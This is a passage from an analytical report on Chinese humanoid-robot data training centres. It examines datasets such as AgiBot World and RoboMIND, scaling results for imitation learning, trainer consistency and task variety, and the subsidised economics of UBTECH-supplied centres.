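A gripper with 2 centimetres to spare around a cup would succeed after ten seconds with any of the three models. After 30 seconds, only the model that corrects itself would succeed, although all three make the same new error each second. A model can learn this kind of correction from recordings of slips and recoveries. Predicting in chunks also helps, because the model makes 30 decisions in half a minute instead of 900. But a robot that carries out the whole chunk before looking again can't react to a slip for up to a second.

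### What AgiBot World taught

Bu and colleagues gave each attempt 1 point for full success and a fraction for partial success. A robot that always completed three of four equal steps would score 0.75, although its success rate would be zero. In their summary, they call some of these scores success rates, which makes the results sound better than they are.

The researchers tested the data on an existing model, RDT, the predecessor of Tsinghua's RDT2. They pre-trained one copy on Open X-Embodiment and another on AgiBot World, then trained both further on demonstrations of the test tasks. The tasks were putting a bag of snacks on a shelf, clearing a table and wiping up water, with ten attempts at each task in each condition. In familiar conditions, the average score was 0.47 with Open X-Embodiment and 0.77 with AgiBot World. The scores were 0.38 and 0.67 under changes less demanding than an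 unfamiliar room: moving objects, adding distracting ones or rewording the instruction.

Robots trained on an early, 236-hour release of AgiBot World also outscored those trained on roughly 2,000 hours of Open X-Embodiment data, by 0.68 to 0.47 in familiar conditions. This supports the case for consistent, carefully checked data. But the test tasks came from AgiBot World, which favours it in the comparison, and part of the gain probably came from training on the robot and tasks used in the test.

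A second experiment compared models that were all pre-trained on AgiBot World. Over five tasks with 30 attempts each, GO-1 scored 0.78 on average, ranging from 0.60 on the hardest task to a perfect 1.00 on the easiest. RDT averaged 0.46, and GO-1 without the stage that predicts codes averaged 0.66. The experiment shows that the design of the model matters, but it provides little evidence about the data, because every model had the same data.

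Shi, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the data more directly in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). Some of them work at AgiBot, so the test was not independent. They trained GO-1 on different amounts of AgiBot World data, then on the same demonstrations of four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. They ran 30 attempts at each task, in familiar and changed conditions.

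| Demonstrations in pre-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 |
| 250,000 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 0.58 |

The first 100,000 demonstrations added 0.19 to the score, and the next 900,000 added only 0.11. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve in which the shortfall from a perfect score is 1.24*N*^(−0.08), where *N* is the number of demonstrations. On that curve, ten times as much data cuts the shortfall by about 17 per cent. Ten million demonstrations, roughly the yearly output CAICT credits to all three Shijingshan phases, would raise the score from 0.58 to about 0.65. Halving the shortfall would take several thousand times as much data.

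So the million demonstrations clearly helped, but adding more of the same would make a robot reliable only very slowly. But the curve describes only one model and one style of data, and Shi and colleagues found a more efficient way to improve the score.

Their method deals with differences in trainers' speed. If two trainers follow the same path, but one works twice as fast, the same starting image leads to two different one-second chunks, and the model has to learn both. The researchers trained a small model to estimate the usual speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match. They did not use a single speed throughout, because inserting a plug requires slower movements than reaching for it.

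With a tenth of AgiBot World, this raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same score GO-1 had reached without it from 250,000 demonstrations. The score for pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, but was still poor. A training centre may gain as much from teaching everyone to work at a similar pace as from a great deal of extra recording.

The same researchers tested whether data from one make of robot can help another. A shared centre like Kylin depends on the answer. They pre-trained one copy of RDT on AgiBot World and another on Open X-Embodiment. They then trained both copies on demonstrations from a two-armed AgileX robot, with 100 for each of five tasks. The AgiBot copy scored 0.43 overall and the Open X-Embodiment copy scored 0.38. The AgiBot copy did better on four tasks but worse at folding shorts, where it scored 0.48 against 0.65.

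In a simulated test on another arm, training on Open X-Embodiment gave slightly better results when the model was adapted with only 125 demonstrations per task. The two datasets were level at 250, and AgiBot World was ahead after that. The margins are small, and the result favours a company with a single-robot dataset. Still, data from many robots does not seem to be essential if the recordings from one are consistent and the new robot can provide some demonstrations.

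### RoboMIND and the suit that steers Tien Kung

The Beijing team's *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes 107,000 demonstrations of 479 tasks, totalling 305.5 hours. The team used four kinds of robot: two single arms, Franka's Panda and Universal Robots' UR5e; the two-armed AgileX; and Tien Kung, a humanoid developed by the Beijing centre. About 30,000 of the demonstrations come from simulation and about 15,000 from Tien Kung.

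To control Tien Kung, trainers wore Xsens motion-capture suits. The suit recorded the movement of the trainer's joints, and software passed each movement to the robot's corresponding joint. Wu and colleagues consider the suit more accurate than a headset or cameras, though they did not publish a test comparing them. Trainers controlled the single arms with 3D-printed copies of the arms, and the AgileX by moving a second pair of arms by hand.

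Reviewers watched the videos for eight kinds of fault, including jerky movements, repeated attempts to grasp and grippers that left the camera's view. The team published 5,000 failed attempts separately, with their causes. In one, a plate slips because the trainer misses the slot in a rack. In another, the gripper opens by accident and drops a carrot.

In the first experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch, one for each of 45 tasks, and gave each model ten attempts. ACT, the type of model that tended to replay its recordings in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts with the AgileX, 38 per cent with the UR5e, 34 per cent with Tien Kung and 31 per cent with the Franka arm. Poor positioning was the most common cause of failure.

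ACT did worse on the Franka than on the AgileX, even though the Franka's tasks were shorter and gave errors less time to build up. The average Franka recording has fewer than 200 steps, while the average AgileX recording has more than 500. The cameras on the AgileX's arms may have made it easier for the model to see and correct errors, but the two robots also did different tasks.

Wu and colleagues traced some of the failures to the trainers' habits. Some trainers had been told to place objects at random but hadn't, which left some positions out of the training data. Others probably closed the gripper so fast that only a few images captured the movement. A centre could correct both faults by changing its instructions, without increasing the number of demonstrations.

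In the most important experiment, the team tested two general robot models, RDT and CrossFormer. They trained one copy of each model only on a small set of demonstrations of the test tasks, about 1 per cent of RoboMIND. They pre-trained another copy on the whole dataset before training it on the same small set. Each robot attempted each of five tasks ten times, so the results below are successes out of 50.

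| Robot | RDT, small set only | RDT, after all of RoboMIND | CrossFormer, small set only | CrossFormer, after all of RoboMIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | 22 | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Tien Kung | 18 | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| AgileX | 39 | 47 | 0 | 38 |

Overall, RDT's success rate rose from 53 to 71 per cent and CrossFormer's from 16 to 63 per cent. These are true success rates, and the gains are too large to be luck. But the full dataset includes the test tasks, so the pre-trained copies had trained on more examples of them. The experiment shows that robots can learn the recorded tasks from the recordings, but it is weaker evidence that they learn skills they can apply elsewhere.

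The researchers also pre-trained RDT again without the humanoid data. Successes on the Franka arm then fell from 34 to 30 out of 50 attempts. The humanoid data may have helped a quite different robot, but a difference of four attempts could easily be chance.

### A different tablecloth

In the next test, the Franka arm had to put bread on a plate, first in familiar conditions, then with different food, and then on three tablecloths with unfamiliar patterns. Each model had ten attempts in each condition. OpenVLA, an earlier model, was trained only on the smaller set of Franka demonstrations.

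| Change | OpenVLA | RDT | CrossFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Banana instead of bread | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Corn | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Apple | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| First new tablecloth | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second new tablecloth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third new tablecloth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RDT and CrossFormer did fairly well with a banana, which is shaped roughly like the bread, and badly with an apple. They succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on the familiar background but in 4 of 60 on the new tablecloths, although the plate, the bread and the movement were the same. The models had evidently learned to rely on the look of the table as well.

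Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's backgrounds are rather simple. The result is a strong reason to be cautious about success rates measured in a centre's own mock rooms, such as Shijingshan's 95 per cent, because a robot can do a task almost perfectly there and still fail when someone changes the tablecloth.

### Six robots and harder tasks

*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moved on to tasks that need two arms. It contains 310,000 demonstrations from six robot bodies, totalling over 1,000 hours. These include 20,000 in which the robot also travels around and 12,000 with touch data. The paper is inconsistent about how the Tien Kung demonstrations were recorded. One passage describes motion-capture suits, and another describes a device with small copies of the robot's arms. The team may have used both.

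The team tested eight types of model on 38 tasks that together covered all six robot bodies, with ten attempts at each task. XR-1, some of whose developers also worked on RoboMIND 2.0, did best, succeeding in about 41 per cent of attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in about 28 per cent and ACT in 14 per cent. On Tien Kung's six tasks, which included stacking cups and pouring oil on a gear, XR-1 reached 62 per cent and π0.5 32 per cent.

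These figures show how hard the tasks are, but they do not measure what the whole dataset adds, because the experiment did not compare models with and without it. All eight models failed every time on two tasks. In these, the Franka arms had to sort 12 loose letters, in one case by putting "new" in one tray and "map" in another.

New objects reduced success rates less than they had in the first RoboMIND. XR-1 and π0.5 each had an 80 per cent success rate at stacking bowls, whether the colours were familiar or new. With cone-shaped bowls, XR-1 succeeded 70 per cent of the time and π0.5 60 per cent. When the testers replaced wooden blocks with magnetic ones, π0.5's success rate fell from 60 to 40 per cent and XR-1's from 40 to 30. These results are encouraging, but they cover two tasks on one kind of robot, and the test did not include new backgrounds or rooms.

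Touch data also seemed to help. On four tasks with a mobile AgileX robot, adding readings from touch sensors raised XR-1's average from 33 to 50 per cent and π0.5's from 18 to 30 per cent. The sensors were made by Tashan, the company behind the third phase at Shijingshan.

RoboMIND 2.0 provides some of the most direct evidence on whether failed attempts are useful for training. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, MIND-2, for three jobs shared by two robots in a mock supermarket, factory and laboratory. They gave the last step of each successful recording a value of +1 and the last step of each failure −1, with values slightly closer to zero for earlier steps. The model used these values to estimate how well each situation usually turned out. It then gave the most weight to copying actions that led to better results than expected.

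MIND-2's average success rate was 77 per cent when it was trained on 200 successes and no failures. The rate rose to 93 per cent with equal numbers of successes and failures, then fell to 83 per cent with twice as many failures as successes. If each job had ten attempts, as in the main tests, the best result is only five more successes in 30 than training on successes alone. The experiment supports keeping failures, but it can't establish the best proportion.

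### Commands that did not match the motion

The Qwen Team wanted to train its model on nine public robot datasets, including AgiBot World and both versions of RoboMIND. One of its checks compared the timing of the commands in each file with the timing of the robot's movements. A command should come before the movement it causes or at the same moment, so if an arm appears to move before its command, the clocks are wrong or some data are missing.

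The program first smoothed both signals and shifted them in time to find the best match. It then measured how often each joint moved in the same direction as its command. If the command for an elbow changes 100 times and the elbow moves the same way in 55 cases, the agreement is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The team usually required 0.6 to 0.7 and threw out recordings in which a joint fell short.

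In RoboMIND's data from UR arms, 81 per cent of the recordings failed. A constant time lag is unlikely to fully explain the failures, because the program had already allowed for a delay. RoboMIND's reviewers could hardly have noticed the fault, because their eight criteria concern what a person can see in the video. The video can show an arm putting an apple neatly in a bowl even if the commands in the file would not reproduce the movement.

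If the figure refers to the first RoboMIND, which has about 25,000 UR5e demonstrations, then some 20,000 failed, or about a fifth of the dataset. The Qwen report doesn't establish whether the other four fifths are sound, because it gives no failure rates for the other robots. The cause may be specific to the UR arm's recording system, since trainers steered the Franka arm with the same kind of device and the report describes severe problems only in certain subsets. The report lists about 1,400 hours for the two versions of RoboMIND, but that is roughly their full length and was probably counted before the check.

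Even the recordings that failed may have some value. ACT succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts with the UR5e, more than with the Franka. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by training a model to predict the positions the arm reached instead of the commands, as Shi and colleagues suggest for robots that do not follow commands precisely. This works only if the measured positions and the images are correctly timed.

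*EWAM* (2026), which describes another robot model, reports that most of the public datasets its developers inspected have the same problem as RoboMIND, with mismatches of varying severity between commands and movements. The developers wrote software to remove the affected recordings and ended up with about 1,800 hours for pre-training. Any centre could run a similar check overnight and catch a fault before trainers repeat it for months.

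### Later models and the lack of an independent test

Other developers use these datasets. The Qwen Team built a training collection that came to about 38,100 hours after its checks. AgiBot World supplied about 2,400 of those hours and the two versions of RoboMIND about 1,400, together a tenth of the total. Software produced nearly two thirds of the collection by converting videos of people into robot demonstrations. The resulting model came first in its category of RoboChallenge, a public ranking, with a 20 per cent improvement over the previous best.

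That is good evidence that open data can help to produce a leading model, but how much either dataset contributed is unknown. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without, for example, AgiBot World, then testing both versions in rooms that were not in their training data. The published comparisons of this kind come from the teams that made the datasets, and none includes a truly unfamiliar home or factory.

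AgiBot has since begun a new series, AGIBOT WORLD 2026, which it records with its newer G2 robot in a less scripted way. The September 2026 instalment has only 11,430 demonstrations of 14 tasks, according to AgiBot (2026). It includes 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed attempts by robots acting on their own, along with human corrections. The robots' own failures make up 12 per cent of this instalment, whereas recoveries from errors made up about 1 per cent of the original dataset.

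## Shandong: which tasks are taught, and why variety matters

The models that failed on RoboMIND's new tablecloths had probably trained on recordings of too few tables. Each training centre decides how many tables, rooms and tasks to record. In Shandong, one centre covers many trades, while another covers only elderly care.

### The robots that carry trays

In March 2026 El.kz reported that dozens of humanoids at an unnamed centre in Shandong were learning to carry trays, fold clothes and fetch water from shelves. The story almost certainly comes from Xinhua's *Beyond spectacles, humanoid robots exploring wider applications* (2026), which had described the same three tasks 12 days earlier. Xinhua identifies the site as the Leju (Jinan) humanoid robot data training centre, which is in the provincial capital and headed by Su Kairui.

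The centre is in Pingyin, a county on the edge of Jinan, and opened in November 2025. China Daily's *Training center in Jinan fuels evolution of humanoid robots* (2026) reports 45 humanoids and 11 mock settings in 4,000 square metres. Trainers use VR headsets and hand controllers to make the robots lift a pot or swipe a hotel key card. None of these articles names the model of robot or the owner of the site. Since Leju is involved, the robot is most likely its Kuavo, the model used at Shijingshan.

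The centre expects to produce three million data entries a year. If each entry is a recording, each robot makes about 220 a day over 300 working days, close to the rate at Shijingshan. An earlier China Daily article calls the entries "data points", but a single movement generates thousands of data points, so three million would be perhaps a day's work.

Jinan's government wants the centre to draw on Pingyin's strengths in elder care and rose processing. But no report mentions a robot handling roses, and the tasks that reports do mention are common across China.

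### Handing over a bottle of water

Qingdao's civil affairs bureau leads a more specialised centre, the Qingdao Training Center for Elderly Care Robots. Forty-five companies have placed 210 products there, according to Xinhua's *Nursing homes lead the way in China's robot boom* (2026). CAICT lists 11 settings in five groups: care homes, medical institutions, community care, care at home and campus services. The planned training ranges from dementia screening and rehabilitation to emotional support and safety patrols.

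The humanoid training is much narrower. *“机器人保姆”炼成记* (Gao and Xu, 2026), a feature in the Shandong newspaper Qilu Evening News, describes a trainer surnamed Xiang teaching a Robotera humanoid to fetch a bottle of water. Wearing a VR headset, Xiang steers the robot to a table without hitting the chairs, adjusts its hand and grips the bottle without crushing it. The robot then turns and holds the bottle out level with an old person's palm. When the robot arrived, shortly before the Spring Festival in February, it couldn't hold a cup steadily. By April it could usually deliver one to the person's hand.

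Medicine boxes come next, because they are smaller and need a more accurate grip. Fetching medicine, folding clothes and pushing wheelchairs come later. Xinhua describes another robot at the centre that already folds sweaters thousands of times a day, and one that practises carrying plates. A companion robot there, made by the appliance maker Hisense, is learning to chat, patrol a home and raise the alarm after a fall.

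Care work demands more safety than factory work because the robot's mistakes can hurt someone frail. For now, Xiang's robot avoids touching people. It holds the bottom of the bottle, and the old person takes the top. Helping people out of bed will require physical contact, which Xiang expects to need much finer control of force. Even without contact, a robot can hurt someone by spilling a hot drink. If it hands over 20 drinks a day and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it will still fail about once every five days.

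People are also less predictable than parts on a production line. During a trial at a Qingdao nursing home, a resident told a smart bed in dialect that they wanted to lean back. The bed didn't move, because it recognised only standard commands such as "raise the headrest", and the manufacturer had to rebuild the bed's language software. A Hisense engineer estimates that training can prepare the companion robot for 80 per cent of situations at home, and that it will have to adapt to the rest in use.

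A national pilot scheme for care robots, which runs from 2025 to 2027, requires trials of at least six months, according to a notice from the industry and civil affairs ministries. A robot for private homes must be tested in at least 200 of them, which amounts to about 36,000 days of use if every household takes part for the full six months. A robot for institutions or communities must be tested in at least 20 sites. Yu Heng, a civil affairs official in Qingdao, expects humanoid service robots to take about five years to reach care homes.

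### Why most centres have a mock factory

CAICT's survey of published plans shows that centres prefer work that is easier to control.

| Setting | How common | Typical tasks | CAICT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 86 per cent of centres | Sorting, carrying, assembly, inspection | Clear tasks, controlled surroundings, obvious commercial value |
| Homes and shops | Next most common | Cleaning, folding, restocking, serving | Homes vary greatly; shops have clearer routines and tolerate more errors |
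| Health and elder care | Less common | Monitoring, massage, help with diagnosis | High safety demands, hard to make pay |
| Emergencies and dangerous sites | About 25 per cent | Inspection, rescue, maintenance | Costly to copy and dangerous to record, but governments want it |

Moving and storing goods accounts for nearly 40 per cent of the factory settings. These tasks are easy to start with because the robot can pick up the same box from the same shelf all day and the factory can easily check the result.

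Over 60 per cent of centres are general, meaning they cover at least three industries. About 18 per cent, including Qingdao's care centre, serve a single trade. The rest presumably cover two. A single-trade centre usually depends on an organisation that knows the work. In Shenzhen, for example, a cleaning company's subsidiary and AgiBot run a centre where robots learn to scrub toilets and pick up litter.

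General centres appeal to local governments because one site can serve several local industries. A centre in Fangchenggang, a port near the Vietnamese border, has mock metalworks, electrical equipment and a border crossing. But 44 per cent of general centres have the same combination of factory, home and shop. Leju's centre in Ningbo will have nine settings, including home appliances, cars, textiles and commercial services, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robot training ground launched in Ningbo* (2026). Xinhua's *Data training center endows humanoid robots with smarter brains in Qingdao* (2026) lists the tasks at Qingdao's general centre, in Laoshan District, as sorting parcels, restocking shelves, kitchen work and assembling parts.

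### Why a towel is harder than a box

A box keeps its shape, so six numbers describe where it is, three for its position and three for its orientation. If the robot slides one corner five centimetres to the right without turning the box, every other point moves five centimetres too.

A towel has no fixed shape. Describing it with a grid of only ten by ten points takes 300 numbers. If the robot pulls one corner five centimetres, the opposite corner may not move at all, because the cloth between them stretches out or bunches up. Folds also hide parts of the towel from the camera, so two towels that look the same from above may be folded differently underneath. According to eWeek, this lack of a fixed shape is why Chinese centres repeat such tasks so many times.

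Towels are convenient for a training centre. They are cheap and don't break, a trainer can shake one out and start again in seconds, and visitors can see at once whether the robot has succeeded. The difficulty depends on the starting point, since folding a towel already laid flat is far easier than finding its corners in a heap of washing.

CAICT criticises centres for choosing tasks that are easy to record, display and standardise. The centres could use their mock homes to teach laundry, storage, cooking, cleaning and personal care, but they keep returning to folding clothes and towels and tidying tables. One neglected task CAICT suggests is pulling a tangle of wet clothes out of a washing machine, separating them and hanging them up. CAICT also finds too little variation within each task. A centre may record table-tidying on only a few kinds of table, with the same objects in similar arrangements.

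CAICT does not report how often each task occurs, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is. Press reports mention clothes-folding in Jinan, Qingdao and Zhengzhou, which fits the criticism, but they probably exaggerate the problem because photographers also like tasks that are easy to show.

### Thirty-two rooms and one afternoon

The best-known test of whether variation matters is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a bottle, tipped it over a mug and put it on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

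The researchers varied the objects, the surroundings and the number of demonstrations separately. They first recorded 32 objects in one place, then one object in 32 places, and finally 32 places with a different object in each. From each collection they trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or places, using different shares of the demonstrations. They tested the models only with objects or in places missing from the training data. To limit bias, testers ran competing models in random order from identical starting positions.

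Scores rose steadily with the number of objects and places. If *S* is the score, from 0 to 1, and *X* is the number of places, each with its own object, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law:

1 − *S* = *βX*^*α*

Here *β* and *α* are constants, and *α* is negative. With 32 places, the score on the mouse task was 0.93. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but this is a long extrapolation from six points, and they did not test it. The two scores and their place counts imply that *α* is about −0.5, so four times as many places would roughly halve the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

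Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In one experiment, the team had 16 places with four objects in each and trained models on between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations. Scores levelled off at about 800. When each place had one object, scores levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per place. At Jinan's rate, a robot would reach 50 in less than two hours of an eight-hour shift, and after that the trainer would do better to change the scene.

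Lin and colleagues then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places in one afternoon. In eight new places, with two new towels in each, the robot folded the towel in 87.5 per cent of 40 attempts. It unplugged the charger in 90 per cent of attempts.

These results strongly support CAICT's complaint about variation within tasks. They also show a weakness in the design of general centres. The study's robots improved because they trained on the same task in many rooms, but a centre with a mock factory, kitchen and shop may have only one room for each task. CAICT nonetheless cites the study when it explains why centres cover several industries.

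The study doesn't show that 50 demonstrations are enough for the work humanoids do, because each model learned only one short task. The towel needed a single fold, far less work than a heap of laundry. Lin and colleagues expect harder tasks to need more demonstrations. Their collectors could also carry the grippers from room to room, whereas a centre with 45 humanoids in a hall has to vary the surroundings inside that hall. Trainers can easily change tablecloths, lamps and towels, but the study did not test whether rearranging one mock kitchen works as well as recording in 32 real ones.

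### Where variety helps and where it hurts

Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that learns many tasks. They pre-trained three copies of AgiBot's GO-1, each on a different 10% sample of the AgiBot World dataset, then gave all three the same further training.

| Sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| Only the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings from every task | 0.46 |

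The varied sample gave better results even though the tested skills appeared in only 59 per cent of its recordings, compared with 71 per cent in the sample of relevant tasks. Many tasks are tied to a particular place, so the sample with few scenes probably lacked some skills as well. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of having few scenes from the effect of missing skills.

A centre that can't add rooms may be able to add cameras instead. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that recording a demonstration from several angles has a similar effect to changing the scene. However, extra angles don't add variety in the objects themselves, such as different kinds of towel.

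Variation in the trainer's movements, however, can make results worse. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had simulated arms approach an object by paths that ranged from nearly straight to widely curved, and also ran tests on real robots. They measured how much the paths varied in shape, after adjusting for the object's position and the length of the reach. Some variety made the trained models more robust, but too much lowered their success, apparently because the models could not determine which path to follow. π0.5, a model that had already trained on a great deal of other data, did worse as the paths became more varied.

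So trainers should change the table, the towel and the lighting but fold in much the same way each time. Lin and colleagues similarly advise collectors to agree on a method and pace but start the gripper from different positions. A centre can check its trainers' consistency early, because the measure used by Luo and colleagues settles after 50 to 100 successful demonstrations.

### The case for starting with towels

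Centres can reasonably reply that a new centre has to start with simple tasks while it tests its equipment, trains its staff and finds out whether its recordings work. If a model can't learn to fold a flat towel from those recordings, the cause is much easier to identify than it would be with wet laundry. Xiang takes the same approach in Qingdao, starting with a water bottle before the smaller medicine boxes, and hopes to put robots in care homes before private homes.

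CAICT accepts this argument. It recommends starting with one object in a fixed position, then moving on to several in random positions, with things that move and block the view. Most centres are new, so some of the sameness may be temporary.

But this reply is a better argument for easy tasks than for recording them in the same way. Changing a tablecloth costs almost nothing compared with a humanoid, and a centre can do it in its first week. Dozens of centres also don't all need to repeat the same first stage, unless they combine the results. They would first have to agree on how to fold the towel, but if 70 centres then each contributed 50 recordings of that fold, developers would have 3,500 recordings from 70 places, more than twice as many places as Lin and colleagues used.

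## Liuzhou: who pays, and whether selling data can cover the cost

A trainer in Jinan could record fifty good folds of a towel in less than two hours. At a centre in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, an experienced trainer might need 2,500 attempts to get fifty usable recordings. At half a minute per attempt, someone has to pay for about 21 hours of work.

When Reuters visited the Liuzhou centre in April 2026, more than 100 humanoids stood in rows. A dozen trainers with headsets and hand controllers were guiding some of them through simple jobs such as sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. The robots came from UBTECH, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong. In October 2025, UBTECH won an $18 million tender from the Guangxi government to supply robots and related hardware. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025)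 describes what is almost certainly the same deal, a 126-million-yuan contract centred on the Walker S2 humanoid for a data-collection centre in Guangxi.

The Liuzhou centre wants to sell its recordings to factories. But three staff members told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it is expensive to run and its data sells for low prices.

### One usable movement in fifty

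A novice in Liuzhou might get one usable movement from 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one from 50. Trainers in Wuhan reportedly produce about 500 usable data entries a day each. To match that, an experienced Liuzhou trainer would have to make 25,000 attempts in an eight-hour shift, or nearly one a second.

The two centres are probably counting different things, because skill alone can't explain such a gap. A usable movement in Liuzhou may be a whole task done cleanly from start to finish, while an entry in Wuhan may be a single step. Suppose a task has ten steps and a trainer does each one cleanly 68 per cent of the time. The whole task will then be clean about once in 50 attempts, or about once in 300 if the rate for each step is 57 per cent. The same trainer could therefore have a yield of 2 per cent or 68 per cent, depending on whether the centre keeps the clean steps from failed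 attempts.

The trainers' inexperience may also have affected the Liuzhou rate. UBTECH was due to deliver the robots by the end of 2025, so the trainers had probably practised with them for only a few months. In Wuhan, one trainer needed a month to learn to carry a tray of drinks with a robot. The Liuzhou rate is also a rough figure from a single visit, so it is better evidence of how hard the work is than of how much the centre produces in a year.

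The robots are also slow. One member of staff said they do simple tasks at 20 per cent of a person's speed or output, and might catch up in two or three years. In January 2026 UBTECH put its Walker S2 at no more than half as efficient as a human worker and set a target of 80 per cent for 2027, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The "no more than half" estimate is consistent with the staff member's 20 per cent, and the two figures may refer to different tasks.

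Slow robots also raise the price of each recorded task, because centres usually charge for recordings by the hour. If a person can move a crate in 10 seconds and the robot takes 50, an hour of recording contains 72 crates instead of 360. At 500 yuan an hour, the buyer pays about 7 yuan for each crate instead of 1.4. This helps explain the interest in recording people without robots, as a project in Suqian does.

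### Robots bought with public money

Another centre full of Walker S2s opened in Zigong, Sichuan, in January 2026. It has a 6,000-square-metre hall where trainers practise jobs such as sorting parcels. According to Xinhua's *Inside China's robot boot camp* (2026), it should produce 15,000 data entries a day at full capacity and up to 3 million high-quality entries a year. Producing 3 million at that rate would take 200 days, so either the centre plans to work 200 days a year, or it works about 300 and expects to reject a third of its entries.

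UBTECH valued the Zigong contract at 159 million yuan. A larger contract, for 264 million yuan, came from Fangchenggang, a port in Guangxi, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*. It covers a data-collection centre and an AI education project. These two contracts and Liuzhou's total 549 million yuan, half of the 1.1 billion yuan in Walker orders that UBTECH had received in 2025 by late November.

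These orders changed UBTECH's business. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids, and the growth rate it gives implies sales of three in 2024. Revenue from these robots and related services rose from 36 million yuan to 821 million, which was 41 per cent of the company's total. The combined value of the three contracts equals two thirds of that 821 million, but some of it will probably count as 2026 revenue, since deliveries under the Fangchenggang contract were not due to start until December.

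According to Reuters, UBTECH won contracts worth at least $123 million in the last quarter of 2025 to supply state-owned enterprises with humanoids and related technology, slightly more than its humanoid revenue of $122 million for the whole year. A contract signed in one year may bring in revenue the next, so these figures don't mean that all its sales were to the state. But its humanoid business would clearly have been far smaller without state customers.

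The dependence seems to have continued. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 590 million yuan in revenue from 921 humanoids, nearly half of the company's total. The company booked 569 million of this under "other sector-tailored" robots, a category that probably includes the training centres along with factories and exhibition halls. Education accounted for the remaining 21 million, and the logistics category had no humanoid revenue.

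UBTECH is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Reuters examined nearly 1,000 completed government tenders for humanoids, training systems, equipment and demonstration projects, and found at least this much spending:

| First half of | State purchases |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 million |
| 2025 | $62 million |
| 2026 | $230 million |

Spending rose 38-fold in two years. The amount that went to training centres is unknown, but state buyers matter across the market. *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that state-owned enterprises placed many of 2025's humanoid orders, which were worth over 2 billion yuan in total.

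Governments also fund the industry in other ways. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, has a 10-billion-yuan government fund for humanoids, Emirates247 reports. Beijing's E-Town technology zone gives robot companies free workspace, sales subsidies and vouchers for buying data. A local government may therefore help pay for the robots, the building and customers' purchases of the recordings.

The supplier can gain even if a centre sells no data. UBTECH builds and operates data-collection centres in several places, and plans to use them to gather more than ten million pieces of industrial data a year for its own models. In Fangchenggang, the city's investment company runs the centre jointly with UBTECH. Public money pays for UBTECH's robots, and the recordings then help UBTECH make better ones. It isn't clear what, if anything, UBTECH pays for this data.

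A city may be content with a training centre that loses money if it gains a factory and its suppliers in return. In 2025, UBTECH was building business parks in Jiujiang and Wuxi, which both have data-collection centres. It also has an office in Liuzhou. This fits the aim of attracting robot companies, but it doesn't prove that the cities exchanged orders for investment.

The arrangement has risks for UBTECH as well. It lost 790 million yuan in 2025, including 151 million in write-downs on money customers owed it. It blamed the write-downs mainly on late payment by some government-related customers. In the first half of 2026 it wrote down another 91 million, compared with 1.3 million a year earlier. If centres can't earn enough to pay their suppliers, the robot maker may bear the loss.

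### What a centre costs

A general training centre of several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to over 100 million yuan to set up, according to CAICT. The robots are the largest expense.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 100 humanoids | Tens of millions of yuan |
| Other recording equipment | Millions |
| Mock settings | 1 million to 10 million or more |
| Computing | 1 million or more to build, or a similar amount each year to rent |
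| Network | Over 1 million |
| Staff, maintenance and utilities | Several million a year |

Realistic settings can be expensive. A system of adjustable outdoor slopes costs hundreds of thousands of yuan, and a machine that tests robots in heat, damp and vibration costs millions.

CAICT then considers a centre that costs 50 million yuan to build and produces 100,000 hours of data a year. If the centre sells every hour and has no other income, it takes more than three years to recover the investment. CAICT calls this the ideal case. CAICT doesn't give the price it assumes, but a payback time of just over three years implies a surplus of about 16 million yuan a year, or 160 yuan an hour.

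An output of 100,000 hours a year looks optimistic for a centre of that size. At CAICT's own rate of 600 useful hours per robot per year, it would take 167 robots. Even at $46,000 each, the average 2025 price of Leju's Kuavo according to Reuters, the robots alone would use up the 50 million yuan. The centre must either get many more useful hours from each robot or collect some of its data from people working without robots, and that data sells for much less.

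The UBTECH contracts suggest far higher costs. The next table spreads each project's cost over five years, which is a guess at how long the equipment stays useful. The hours for Liuzhou and Zigong are also estimates, based on 300 working days and on recording rates at other centres.

| Case | Cost in yuan | Hours a year | Cost per hour |
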